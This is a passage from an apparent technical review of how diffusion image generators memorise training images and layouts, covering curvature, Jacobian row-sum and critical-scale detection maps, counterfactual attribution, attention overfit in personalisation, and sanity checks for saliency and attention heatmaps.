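One baseline is the same model with an empty prompt. Another is an earlier version of the model with the same prompt, such as Stable Diffusion 1.1 when testing 1.4. Structure that both versions have learned should cancel, leaving the extra curvature due to overfitting.

The full table of second derivatives is too large to compute, so the method estimates its diagonal. It multiplies the table by a random vector of +1s and −1s, then multiplies each entry of the result by the matching entry of that vector. The off-diagonal terms cancel on average, so the method repeats this 16 times at the last denoising step and takes the mean.

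On the Stable Diffusion 1.4 templates, subtraction raised the mean IoU from 0.586 to 0.899 with the empty prompt and to 0.921 with the earlier version. With whole-image copies and ordinary images included, the two scores were 0.953 and 0.867, compared with 0.564 for Bright Ending.

The advantage is less clear on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where Bright Ending scored 0.933 on templates and the curvature differences scored 0.943 and 0.947. With ordinary images added, Bright Ending led with 0.956, against 0.866 and 0.828. Kim and Lee attribute its success to the plain floors in many of the pictures, which is plausible given how it fails elsewhere. The strict scoring of ordinary images probably contributed too, since the curvature maps lose a whole point on an image for a few stray pixels.

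They saw the effect of stray pixels directly in a cheaper variant. It replaces second derivatives with the squared difference between two scores, where a score is the gradient of the log-density and points towards more probable images:

Δs_i = (score_i of the model with the prompt − score_i of the baseline)²

With the earlier model as baseline, this variant scored 0.863 on templates but 0.654 on the full set. Nearly 90% of the ordinary images had at least one pixel above the cut-off that worked best for the templates. Many of these false alarms were isolated points that nobody would mistake for a body, but they lower the IoU as much as a false silhouette does. Smoothing each map over 13 × 13 pixels removed many of them and raised the full-set score to 0.820.

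The baseline can itself contain memorisation. Stable Diffusion 2.0 worked as the baseline for version 2.1 even though it already reproduces training images. To see why, Kim and Lee trained a small model on 10,000 points in a plane, 0.5% of them in a tight duplicated cluster. The model was already generating points from the cluster after 20,000 training updates, but the curvature there kept rising until training ended at 60,000, while the curvature at the ordinary points levelled off early. Subtracting an earlier version removes the curvature that has levelled off and leaves some of the curvature that is still rising. They offer this as a partial explanation, since a plane of points is far simpler than a collection of images.

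These maps show only verbatim copying. A celebrity's face or an artist's style can be memorised as a concept that appears in many poses and places, in which case no particular part of the picture stays fixed. A blank curvature map is therefore no evidence that a figure is free of memorisation in this wider sense.

### Telling a stored value from a smooth one

Both baselines are sometimes unavailable. A model that works without prompts has no empty prompt to compare with, and developers rarely release earlier versions. Mahajan and colleagues avoid needing a baseline by using more of the sensitivity table. Let J_ij be the signed sensitivity of output pixel i to input pixel j, with the output scaled so that J_ii = 1 for a denoiser that changes nothing. Curvature depends only on the diagonal entry J_ii, which can be small for two different reasons, as three simplified cases show.

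| What the denoiser does at a pixel | Diagonal entry | Sum of the row |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the noisy value | 1 | 1 |
| Averages 100 noisy pixels of a plain wall | 0.01 | 1 |
| Returns a stored value | 0 | 0 |

The diagonal hardly distinguishes the wall from the stored value, but the row sum does. JaRS, short for Jacobian row sums, turns this into a map:

s(i) = the sum, over latent channels, of (1 − the sum of J_ij over all places j in that channel)

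The test adds a small constant to one whole channel of the noisy grid and measures how much of that shift remains at each location after denoising. Nearly all of it should remain in newly generated areas, and almost none in a stored area. This takes two runs of the network per channel, one shifted up and one shifted down.

Mahajan and colleagues checked the prediction by computing the whole table for 37 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The median row sum was 0.88 in ordinary images, 0.89 outside the copied parts of template images, and 0.41 inside them. The copied parts still responded somewhat to the input, so the zero in the table is an idealisation.

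Their analysis of a plain region also shows what the row sum cannot distinguish. Suppose N pixels share one unknown brightness, and τ² is the variance of that brightness before the denoiser receives the noisy image. The row sum for the best possible denoiser is

g = Nα²τ² / (σ² + Nα²τ²)

With N = 100 and α = σ = 1, a variance τ² of 1 gives a row sum of 0.99, and a variance of 0.001 gives 0.09. Either a stored picture or a prompt that leaves no doubt about the content can make τ² this small. Mahajan and colleagues found the latter in ordinary images with uniform studio backgrounds, which the map can mark as memorised.

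They deal with these false alarms in JaRS+, which adds a check on the whole image. After 5 of the 50 denoising steps, it takes the 90th percentile of the map and returns an empty map if that value is below a threshold. Otherwise it returns the map from a later step (step 15 for the two Stable Diffusion models). The table gives the mean IoU with and without the check, and for the best of Kim and Lee's difference methods in the same tests.

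| Test set | Best difference method | JaRS without the check | JaRS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, templates | 0.913 | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| The same, with ordinary images | 0.950 | 0.619 | 0.975 |
| The same, with whole-image copies as well | 0.945 | 0.637 | 0.940 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, templates and ordinary images | 0.887 | 0.571 | 0.989 |
| Realistic Vision, all three kinds | 0.951 | 0.612 | 0.849 |
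| Unconditional model, watermarks | 0.439 | 0.836 | 0.638 |
| Unconditional model, all three kinds | 0.666 | 0.909 | 0.869 |

Removing the image-level check lowers the score from 0.975 to 0.619. Half of that set is templates and half is ordinary images, so if JaRS still scored about 0.97 on the templates, an average of 0.619 would mean that only about 27% of the ordinary images came out blank. A stricter cut-off would blank more of them but would also erase parts of the true regions. A map can therefore outline copied regions almost perfectly and still mark a region in most images that contain no copy. This problem can't be detected from the shape of a marked region or from a high score on known copies.

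The check itself makes mistakes. With a perfect image-level detector, the same maps would have scored 0.945 on Realistic Vision instead of 0.849. For the unconditional model, which works without prompts, removing the check improved every score, including the one for watermarks, which rose from 0.638 to 0.836. Mahajan and colleagues had trained this model on 70,000 photographs of faces, with a watermark pasted at a random position in a tenth of them. This is a clean test of copied content, but it doesn't fully test memorised layout because the model memorised the watermark's shape without a fixed position.

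The step matters as much as the formula. At the last step, where Kim and Lee compute their maps, JaRS did no better on Stable Diffusion templates than marking the whole image. Mahajan and colleagues chose the steps and the threshold using a fifth of the labelled cases, whereas Kim and Lee's published settings needed no such tuning on Stable Diffusion. When all methods were tuned the same way, JaRS+ was still best in eight of ten tests.

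### Holding on to an image as the noise level rises

López Amado and colleagues measure how firmly a model retains a given picture. They fix the noise level σ, feed the picture x to the denoiser D, and keep feeding the output back in without adding noise:

x₀ = x, and then xₖ₊₁ = D(xₖ) at the fixed noise level σ

At low noise levels the picture hardly changes. At higher levels it drifts towards an average of many training pictures. The critical scale marks the changeover:

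σ_c(x) = the largest σ at which xₖ stays within a set distance of x for K rounds

For a perfect denoiser, this number should in theory rise with a picture's distance from other training pictures and with its number of copies. If a picture makes up a small share θ of the training data and lies at distance d from its only neighbour, which makes up the rest, its critical scale is about d / √(2 log(1/θ)). Doubling the distance doubles the critical scale, while doubling the picture's share from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 raises it by only about 4%.

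An experiment on CIFAR-10 supports the link with memorisation. López Amado and colleagues trained a model on the full dataset, with 64 of the images repeated between 2 and 800 times. Images that appeared once had a median critical scale of 0.142, while the medians for those with at least 8 copies were between 1.04 and 1.43. In a public version of the same model, trained without the repeats, the same 64 images had values between 0.12 and 0.27. Because the images were the same in both models, the repetition caused the difference.

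For a text-to-image model, they compare the critical scale with and without the caption:

caption gap = log σ_c(x with caption c) − log σ_c(x with an empty caption)

Applying the test separately at each place on the latent grid gives a map of such gaps, taken as absolute values. Each map was averaged into a single score to separate 24 template images from 94 ordinary training images on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The AUC, which is the chance that a memorised image scores above an ordinary one, was 0.993, compared with 0.879 for the absolute gap over the whole image. That fits the idea that a whole-image measure dilutes local copying, although an older score based on the prompt alone reached 0.999.

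The evidence that the map is spatially accurate is weaker. López Amado and colleagues generated five images from each training caption and compared by eye. In one example, the gap is large over a room that all the images share and close to zero over a curtain whose pattern varies. They did not score the maps against masks, and they say that the precision of the localisation still needs measuring. The map also shows the absolute value of the gap, so a bright area could mean that the caption either strengthens or weakens retention there. When they paired template images with the captions of other memorised images, the signed gap for the whole image separated correct from incorrect pairs with an AUC of 0.939, while the average of the local map had an AUC of 0.458, slightly worse than chance.

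The sign of the gap also shows that the model can retain some pictures without their captions. With unrelated captions, some images had strongly negative gaps, meaning the model retained them better with no text at all. It was also better at filling in a masked quarter of these images without a prompt. This kind of memory is a problem for Kim and Lee's empty-prompt baseline, because subtracting the baseline would remove some of the curvature the memory causes. It is also a problem for heatmaps of individual words, because if the layout comes from memory that doesn't depend on the text, the map for "person" can only follow that layout.

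A model may also retain images that it hardly ever generates. In another experiment, López Amado and colleagues added unusual images to a training set of 10,000 and drew 100,000 samples from the resulting model. The critical scale flagged 88.2% of the added coloured digits that never appeared in the samples, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Searching generated images for copies can therefore miss what the model has stored. This matters less for a heatmap of a single generated image, because a memorised layout can affect the heatmap only if it appears in that image.

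### When is an image owed to a training picture?

All these methods look for signs of copying inside the model or in its output. A stricter definition is counterfactual. An image is owed to a training item if removing the item before training, with everything else the same, would change the image. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, turn this into a number. Let y be an image from the full model, and let y′ᵢ be the image that the model would have produced from the same noise and prompt without item i. The counterfactual radius is

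CR(y) = the largest distance between y and any y′ᵢ

A small radius means that no single item made much difference. An item can be one picture, all the pictures of one person, or all the works of one artist.

Training a new model for every removal would take too much compute, so Dai and Gifford built ensembles of diffusion models whose predictions they average. They train a different subset of the models on each item. To remove an item, they drop its subset, and the subsets are chosen to guarantee that at least one remaining model has trained on each of the other items. With ten models and five trained on each item, 252 items can each have a different subset.

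They trained 24 ensembles on 256 to 162,770 images from seven collections, including handwritten digits, faces and paintings. The average radius fell as the training set grew, whether they measured distance in pixels or with a model that compares content. A power law fitted the pixel distances well (R² = 0.85) and the content distances less well (R² = 0.59). The decline also held when the items were people or artists.

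The radius still fell as the training set grew when the researchers split the digits into 96 groups and removed one whole group each time, so the decline doesn't happen just because one image is a smaller share of a larger set. They also retrained 1,280 separate models, each without one image, on sets of 256 and 1,024 digits and found the same decline, so the ensembles were not responsible either.

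Their results also weaken a popular argument for memorisation, which points to the training picture that most resembles the output. In a model trained on 50,000 artworks, the nearest match to one generated image was a landscape by Thomas Jones. With all of Jones's works removed, the model produced nearly the same image. In a model trained on 1,336 artworks, removing the works of the nearest match's painter changed the image substantially. Finding a training photograph with a similar silhouette is therefore weak evidence of a copied layout when the training set is large.

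Large models may still memorise layouts despite this decline. Dai and Gifford report average behaviour, and they note that models trained on around a billion images can still produce near-identical copies, at a rate of around one in a million. Their largest dataset was several thousand times smaller, so applying the trend to commercial models is an extrapolation.

A more basic limitation is that they remove only one training image at a time. Suppose that 50 near-identical product photographs produced a template. Removing one leaves 49, and the model will probably draw the same room in the same place. The radius would be small even though the layout is a copy. Dai and Gifford suspect that this redundancy causes the decline, and suggest that removing duplicates from the training data could make images easier to attribute. The known templates come from near-duplicates, so removing one picture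 would probably not reveal them.

The radius also compares whole images, as the older copy detectors do, so it can't show whether removing a training photograph changed a figure's coat but not its outline, or moved the figure and changed nothing else. Finding out whether the photograph supplied the layout would require measuring changes in the figure's position and outline separately from other changes.

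## Can spatial overfitting be produced on purpose?

Researchers can produce overfitting deliberately by fine-tuning an image generator on a few pictures that share a subject or a layout. They need such models to measure how often a test for memorised layouts is right. If a test flags 30 of 100 heatmaps from an ordinary model, researchers can't tell how many of the 30 flags are correct, because they don't know which layouts came from training images.

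Researchers can count a detector's errors when they know which images are copies. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2026), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, labelled images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by hand and ran a detector that Chen and colleagues built on Bright Ending. It found 72.2% of the template copies, but only 52.0% of the images it flagged were copies, and its overall accuracy was 59.5%. These figures imply that it flagged about half of the images that contained no copy.

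Even a much better test can produce mostly false positives if overfitting is rare. Suppose a test catches 90% of memorised layouts and wrongly flags 10% of the others, and 50 of 1,000 heatmaps show a memorised layout. It will flag 45 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950, so only about a third of the flagged heatmaps will show a memorised layout. A positive result is hard to interpret without both error rates.

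Hand labels also depend on which templates people have already found. Researchers who plant a layout know what the training pictures contained, and they can train a matching model without that layout.

### Teaching a model a new subject

The most common form of deliberately narrow training is personalisation, which teaches a generator one particular subject, such as somebody's dog, from a handful of photographs. Textual inversion keeps the generator's weights fixed and learns a vector for a new word, such as "dog*", adjusting it until the generator denoises the photographs well. Users can then put the new word into any prompt. DreamBooth labels the photographs with a rare token and a class word, as in "a sks dog", and retrains the generator's weights on them. It often adds a prior-preservation loss, which also trains the model on ordinary pictures of the class so that it can still generate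 other dogs.

Tewel, Gal and colleagues (2023) describe "attention overfit", a typical failure of textual inversion, in *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization*. The cross-attention map for "dog*" spreads across the whole image instead of staying on the dog, and the generator draws only the dog, leaving out the rest of the prompt.

The softmax makes this possible because the tokens share a fixed total of attention at each place. Suppose a prompt has five tokens, and four of them have a score of 0 at some place. If the fifth has a score of 1, it gets a weight of 0.40. If training raises its score to 4, it gets 0.93 and leaves 0.07 for the other four. A learned word with high scores everywhere will therefore leave little attention for the other words anywhere.

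Tewel and colleagues showed attention overfit in example images. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance*, measured it on Stable Diffusion 2.1, using 39 subjects and 25 prompts for each. Their score is the learned word's share of all cross-attention, averaged over places and denoising steps:

attention collapse score = 100 × (mean weight of the learned word) / (sum of the mean weights of all words)

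The median was 86%, and the score was above 80% in 94% of cases. When an ordinary word such as "dog" replaced the learned one, attention was distributed fairly evenly across the prompt. If the score counts every token, an average weight of 0.86 requires the learned word to receive more than half of the attention in at least 72% of places and steps. This fits the spread-out maps in the earlier examples.

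The score rose as training continued, and also when Kim and colleagues increased the number of learned words for a subject from one to five. In both cases the images looked more like the subject but matched the prompt less well. Researchers can therefore produce attention overfit at different strengths to find the weakest case that a test can detect.

Swapping "dog*" for "dog" shows that the learned vector causes both the concentrated attention and the poorer match with the prompt. The swap changes the word's values V as well as its keys K, so it doesn't show that the concentrated attention causes the poorer match.

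### Countering attention overfit

Perfusion, Tewel and colleagues' method, treats keys and values separately. They call the keys a "where" pathway, because keys shape the attention map, and the values a "what" pathway, because values carry appearance. In early experiments, they noticed that the weights producing the keys tended to overfit to the layout of the example photographs, so Perfusion locks the keys. For a teddy bear named Hugsy, it uses the keys of the ordinary word "teddy", and training changes only Hugsy's values and word vector.

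By comparison, a version with trained keys matched the text less well and stayed closer to the postures in the training photographs, while the locked versions could draw a cat sitting up like a person to read a book. The keys also seem to affect outlines. When Tewel and colleagues locked a particular pot to the keys for "shoe", the generator drew a shoe in the style of the pot. These comparisons are better evidence than the maps alone that keys influence layout, although the examples are few and the researchers judged the outlines by eye.

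In a user study with 11 subjects and 24 prompts for each, raters ranked three methods by how well their images showed the subject as the prompt described. On a scale where 3 is best and 2 is average, Perfusion scored 2.18, Custom Diffusion (which trains both keys and values) scored 2.06, and DreamBooth scored 1.75. The advantage over Custom Diffusion is small, and raters judged only the images, so the scores do not measure how much the maps improved. Locking the keys also does not fully determine a map, because the learned values still affect later queries through the image.

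*AttnDreamBooth* (2024) takes a different approach, training the word vector for only 60 steps, then the cross-attention layers for 100 and the whole U-Net for 500. Stopping the first stage early limits overfitting of the word vector. Throughout training, a penalty also pushes the map for the new word V to resemble the map for its class word:

penalty = a × (mean of V's map − mean of the class word's map)² + b × (variance of V's map − variance of the class word's map)²

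The numbers a and b set the strength of each part. The penalty discourages a map that is bright everywhere, but the mean and variance do not depend on where the bright values are. A map of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 has the same mean and variance as one of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, so the penalty is the same whether the bright patch is on the left or the right. It could therefore be at its minimum even if a word's map is always bright in the same position.

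In tests on 22 subjects, *AttnDreamBooth* reports scores of 0.2532 for similarity to the prompt and 0.7257 for similarity to the subject. Simply combining textual inversion with DreamBooth gave 0.2578 and 0.7017, so the new method kept the subject's identity better but matched the prompt slightly less well. In a user study with 700 responses, people preferred its images to those of each of four other methods, choosing them between 68.0% and 83.4% of the time.

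Jeong and Kim (2025), in *MINDiff*, leave the training alone and correct a DreamBooth model while it generates. At each cross-attention layer they subtract the subject's contribution from the background:

output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V − λ × mask × softmax(QKₛᵀ/√d)Vₛ

Kₛ and Vₛ come from a short prompt that names only the subject, and λ sets the strength of the subtraction. The mask is 0 where the subject token's attention is above its average and 1 elsewhere. Without the mask, the subtraction removed the dog from a picture of a dog on a beach.

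On Stable Diffusion 1.4, MINDiff with some settings of λ beat DreamBooth with a prior-preservation loss on similarity to both the prompt and the subject, at two of the four strengths of that loss. The improvement was less clear on Stable Diffusion 2.1. MINDiff relies on the attention map to find the subject, so if the map's outline is wrong, the mask protects the wrong area and weakens the subject everywhere else. MINDiff can therefore reduce spreading, but it has no obvious way to free a subject from a fixed position.

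### Planting a template

Personalisation produces overfitting as a side effect. Yarkoni and colleagues set out to produce it deliberately, to study the template memorisation they had found in released models. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on image templates and caption templates that always occurred together. A phrase such as "coffee mug" appeared with a small set of scenes, while the design on the mug varied.

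They began with three photographs of the same mug beside a phone, taken in different parts of their laboratory. They masked a region of each photograph by hand and filled it with simple patterns, without trying to make it look realistic. The fine-tuned model reproduced the templates verbatim. It also produced interpolations, which combine elements of several training pictures, and perturbations, which replace an object in the template with a slightly different one.

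The next stage used three professional mock-ups, which are product photographs with a replaceable design, and blended in the designs as an online shop would. A pair of leaves and a slice of lemon were added to one mock-up. The verbatim copies disappeared, but the interpolations and perturbations remained, and the model still reproduced individual objects from the training pictures.

They also looked for leakage, where a template appears under a prompt for a different product. When they asked for a "skg Tea Cup", the backgrounds mixed the coffee-mug templates or at least repeated their colours and textures. The cups appeared from above, a view absent from the training pictures, and some had new shapes. A planted background can therefore reappear around an object that the model has not copied, so a test should examine the object and its background separately.

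The two stages used different photographs as well as different editing methods, so realism may not be the only reason the verbatim copies disappeared. Yarkoni and colleagues did not count how often each kind of copying occurred or examine attention maps in these experiments. Even so, a test calibrated on copies of crude overlays may miss the subtler traces that realistic pictures leave.

### Maps that spread and maps that stick

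Attention overfit produces heatmaps that spread too far, while a planted layout could produce heatmaps of normal size that repeat the same outline. The table shows how each would probably perform, where a pass means its heatmaps behave like those of a healthy model.

| Test | Map that spreads too far | Map stuck to one outline |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the word's share of attention with that of an ordinary class word | Fails, because the share is much higher | Can pass, because the share may be normal |
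| Compare the map with the object in the picture | Fails, unless the object fills the frame | Passes if the model draws the object inside the outline |
| Ask for the object in another part of the picture | Fails, because no distinct patch moves | Fails if the outline stays where it was |
| Change the seed | Tells little, because a map that covers the frame looks similar each time | Fails if the same outline returns in the same place |

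The attention collapse score works well for detecting maps that spread out, but it averages over positions, which discards the information needed to detect a fixed outline. Measuring overlap with the object can also miss a fixed outline. A test that works on personalised models with attention overfit may therefore be useless for detecting memorised layouts.

### Fixed places against random places

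A more direct calibration would fine-tune two copies of one generator on the same figure. In the training pictures for one copy, the figure always stands in the same place, for example left of centre. In those for the other, its place is random. The backgrounds, captions, figure size, number of pictures and training steps are the same for both. The captions do not mention position. Any automatic mirroring of the pictures has to be off, because it would give the fixed figure two places. (Tewel and colleagues, for example, mirror half of their training pictures unless the object is asymmetric.)

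The researcher then has to check that the planting worked. To study initial noise, Ban and colleagues generated 25 images with different prompts from one noise grid, added up the masks of the detected objects and scaled the total to show how often an object covered each place. The same display would suit the calibration, with masks added up across many seeds as well as prompts. The fixed-place copy should give a sharp figure left of centre, even when the prompt specifies another position, and the random-place copy should give a broad blur. The researcher needs to use the same seeds for both copies so that trigger patches in the noise cannot create a difference between them.

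The test itself is run only then, on unlabelled heatmaps from both copies, and it classifies each heatmap as coming from the fixed-place or the random-place copy. Its detection rate is the share of fixed-place maps it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of random-place maps it flags. One pair of models is not enough, because guessing would identify the fixed-place copy correctly half the time. With ten pairs, each using a different figure and position, guessing would get all ten right only once in 1,024 attempts. Stopping the training at several points would also show how strong the overfitting must be before the test detects it.

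Success would show that the test can detect a fixed position, but not that it can identify a semantic route, because the random-place copy may take its layout from the noise, as the model did in Zhao and colleagues' experiment with randomly placed animals. The random-place copy may also memorise the figure's shape without its position, since every training picture for both copies contains the same outline. Training a third copy on many different figures in random places would help to separate memorised shape from memorised position.

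A fourth copy could have captions that state where the figure stands, so that the text determines its position. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) describes similar controlled training, in which models learn to put objects at specified locations. A model trained on scenes with one to three locations gets a score of +4 if it can handle seven. The score is based on an automated classifier's count of the objects in 1,024 generated images, not on any internal map.

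Nobody seems to have published the comparison between fixed and random places for attention maps. The closest published work is probably Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *APT*, who observed that personalised models memorise spatial arrangements in the early denoising steps, which they call positional overfitting. To counter it, they randomly zoom out from the training photographs by a factor of up to 3 and rotate them by up to 15 degrees. They set the probability of these changes, up to a maximum of 0.8, with an overfitting indicator:

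γ = 1 − exp(−T × (loss of the original model − loss of the fine-tuned model))

Here T is the total number of denoising steps, and the losses are running averages for a given range of noise levels. With T = 1,000, a loss difference of only 0.001 gives γ = 0.63.

This training, together with a change in how the loss weights different steps, reduced the FID from 53.1 to 46.9. FID here measures the distance between images from the personalised model and images from the original Stable Diffusion XL, so a lower value means the model kept more of its earlier behaviour. Chae and colleagues report the two changes together, so the separate effect of moving the subject is unknown. Their indicator also rose most at low noise levels, where the model fills in details, although they say the model memorises layouts at high noise levels. The indicator may therefore respond more to copied texture than to copied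 position.

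## Which control comparisons should a heatmap pass?

Planting a layout in a model requires training, and most people who use heatmaps have only a finished model. They can still compare a heatmap with a control that should do worse, such as a map from a network with random weights or an outline from a different picture. If the control does equally well, the heatmap adds no information beyond it.

These comparisons are necessary because a plausible heatmap need not be faithful. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe a faithful explanation as one that correctly predicts how a model's behaviour changes when someone intervenes on the model, which researchers can test. A faithful heatmap may look implausible, for example like scattered specks, if the model works in a way that people would not expect.

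Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether attention weights are faithful, at first in work on language models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of which words mattered, and that very different weights could give equivalent predictions. They concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on the definition of explanation, and that a fair test has to take the whole model into account. They proposed comparing learned attention with uniform weights, measuring how much it varies between training runs, testing frozen attention weights in a diagnostic model, and training a rival model to use different attention. Even the reliable alternative weights they found did poorly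 in the diagnostic model, so the earlier result did not disprove the usefulness of attention. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues for a neglected option, which is to use saliency methods to find out which inputs mattered, since they were designed for that purpose.

Gradients are not a secure standard for judging attention. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. If an attention map and a gradient map differ, either could be wrong. The dispute also differs for image generators, where cross-attention weights do carry a word's content into the picture, but it is uncertain whether they determine where the figure appears in the finished image.

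### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests for saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels that mattered to an image classifier. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. After each step, they made a new map for the same photograph and compared it with the original map. If the map still outlines a bird when all the weights are random, the outline can't depend on anything the network learned.

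The other test shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of them right. The network can do this only by memorising the label of each picture, and it does no better than guessing on new pictures. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps do not depend on the relationship between pictures and labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight a network's coarse internal features, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. The maps from both failing methods hardly changed, however many layers were random.

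Two other methods, gradient × input and integrated gradients, gave mixed results. In the Inception v3 network, a bird was still recognisable in their maps after several blocks of layers had been randomised. But the signs of the values changed so much that the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once. A viewer who looked only for the bird would have missed this change.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in an image and uses no training data. The two looked strikingly similar, especially for the methods that had failed. Edges can fall on the parts of an object that viewers expect to matter, so viewers can easily mistake them for an explanation.

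They traced this resemblance to the design of the network, using a very small example. It slides a 3 × 3 filter w over the picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

gradient(i, j) = the sum of a(i+k, j+l) × w(k, l), with k and l each running from −1 to 1

Here a is 1 where the filter gave a positive result and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly coloured area, all nine values of a are the same, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some values are 1 and others are 0, which changes the gradient and produces an outline. The outline appears even if the filter weights are random.

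### Noise can pass the test

The weight test has a weakness that Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, demonstrated: it rewards random noise. Researchers often compare the maps before and after scrambling with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, and treat a low value as a good result. One factor in SSIM is

(2 × covariance of the two maps + C) / (variance of the first + variance of the second + C)

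where C is a constant. Suppose that both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. Two identical maps have a covariance of 1 and score 1. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of 0 and score 0.005, which looks like an excellent result for a method that explains nothing. A map that kept some structure, with a covariance of 0.5, would score 0.50 and look much worse.

It might be correct for the map to keep that structure. Scrambling from the output backwards leaves the early layers intact for most of the test, and if they do not respond to a plain lake surface, no later layer can respond to it either. A faithful map should then leave the lake dark before and after scrambling. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry information around a layer and so preserve some of it when that layer is scrambled. Binder and colleagues found that a ResNet-34 gave correlated outputs before and after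 they scrambled one of its layers. In a test that blurred parts of the picture and measured the effect on the prediction, Guided Backpropagation did clearly better than plain gradients, although it had done worse in the weight-scrambling test.

The details of a saliency method also affect its result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that integrated gradients responded to scrambled weights in an image classifier only without the final multiplication by the input, which copies the picture into the map. In a text classifier, the method responded with or without the multiplication.

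Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, kept the scrambling but changed the measurement. Their smooth version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing, which removes much of noisy methods' advantage. It also scrambles the layers nearest the input first. On a VGG-16 network, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise explained only part of the difference.

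Their efficient version avoids comparing the two maps place by place. It sorts the values of each map into bins and calculates the entropy, which is high when the values are spread evenly across the bins:

score = (entropy after scrambling − entropy before) / entropy before

A faithful map should become more complex when the whole network is randomised, giving a positive score. No method was consistently best across the networks and datasets that Hedström and colleagues tested. This version has a drawback for questions about layout because it measures complexity by entropy, which depends on the values in the map but not on their positions. If randomising the network moved a body-shaped patch across the frame without changing the map's values, the score would be 0, the same as if the patch had stayed in place.

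### Scrambling a generator

Attention maps can pass the weight test in a classifier. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) scrambles the weights of a vision transformer's attention layers in stages, keeping the photograph the same, and shows that its maps break down. (The paper's method is also abbreviated to DAAM, but it is unrelated to the DAAM used on image generators.)

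An image generator makes its picture from noise instead of taking a photograph as input, so scrambling its weights destroys the picture too. Even a heatmap that only traced the figure would then lose its shape, so almost any heatmap would pass. The test is useful only if the picture stays intact while the part under test is randomised.

One control is to generate the picture normally and randomise only the key used to compute the heatmap. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues already compute maps with keys that have no influence on the image, and a random key could replace a word's key in the same way. Surprisingly, the resulting map might still outline an object. Suppose the query is (2, 0) everywhere on a figure and (0, 2) everywhere in the background. A random key of (0.7, −0.3) has a dot product of 1.4 with the first and −0.6 with the second. If the other tokens score the same everywhere, the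 random key's map is warm over the whole figure and cold around it.

The key (−0.3, 0.7) would invert the map but leave the outline just as sharp. In this example, the outline comes entirely from the queries, and about half of all random keys would mark the figure. Real queries have many more dimensions and vary within a figure, so random keys should do less well. To measure how much less, a researcher could draw 1,000 random keys with the same length as the key for "person" and record how well each map matches the figure. If 200 of those maps match at least as well as the map for "person", the match is poor evidence that the word's meaning shaped the map.

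The shuffled-label test is easier to apply to image generators, though it requires training. The researcher would shuffle the captions among the training pictures, so that "person" no longer went with pictures of people. The generator could still learn to make pictures, but the word could not carry general information about what a person looks like or where one belongs. If "person" still gave body-shaped maps whenever a figure appeared, those maps would have to come from tracing or from memorised pairs of captions and pictures. Memorised pairs would be likely with a small training set, as they were in the classifiers trained on shuffled labels. There seem to be no published results for either test on an image generator.

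### Does the map mark the right place?

Scrambling can show that a map depends on the model, but not that it marks the right part of a picture. To test that, the control must be another location. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) used such controls on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models answered questions about chest X-rays, such as whether an abnormality was present, and the paper tested whether the heatmaps marked the evidence behind the answers.

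They first used 637 X-rays on which radiologists had drawn a box around the abnormality. They kept the top 10% of each attention map and measured how well it covered the true box, then repeated this with control boxes. The results for the basic version of MedGemma, a medical model, were:

| Box | Attention coverage |
|---|---|
| Drawn by the radiologist | 0.037 |
| The same box, shifted | 0.042 |
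| Random box, far away | 0.052 |
| Random box of a different size | 0.048 |

The true box had the lowest score. Two fine-tuned versions of MedGemma and maps from other groups of layers showed the same pattern.

The second test scored maps against precise masks that radiologists had drawn on 643 X-rays. No map from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its total value inside the mask, but one of the two ordinary X-ray classifiers used for comparison had only about 21%. Some MedGemma maps also scored higher than a shuffled control, so the test does not clearly separate the two kinds of model. An absolute share means little here without a control, partly because a small abnormality leaves most of the picture outside the mask.

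In the third test, which was causal, Sadanandan and Behzadan covered each of 256 image patches with grey in turn and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell. They then compared the resulting map of important patches with the attention map. The rank correlation was between −0.050 and −0.168 for the three main versions of MedGemma, and −0.117 for Qwen3-VL, a general model. These values are close to zero, and the MedGemma correlations were slightly positive, at 0.053 to 0.061, on a second set of X-rays. It therefore seems safer to conclude that attention did not track the important patches than that it avoided them.

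In LLaVA-RAD, another medical model, attention had a positive correlation of 0.137 with the effect of covering image patches. But the model gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when it received only the text, so covering patches had almost no effect. A comparison between a heatmap and a causal map should therefore include a check that the causal map contains a real effect.

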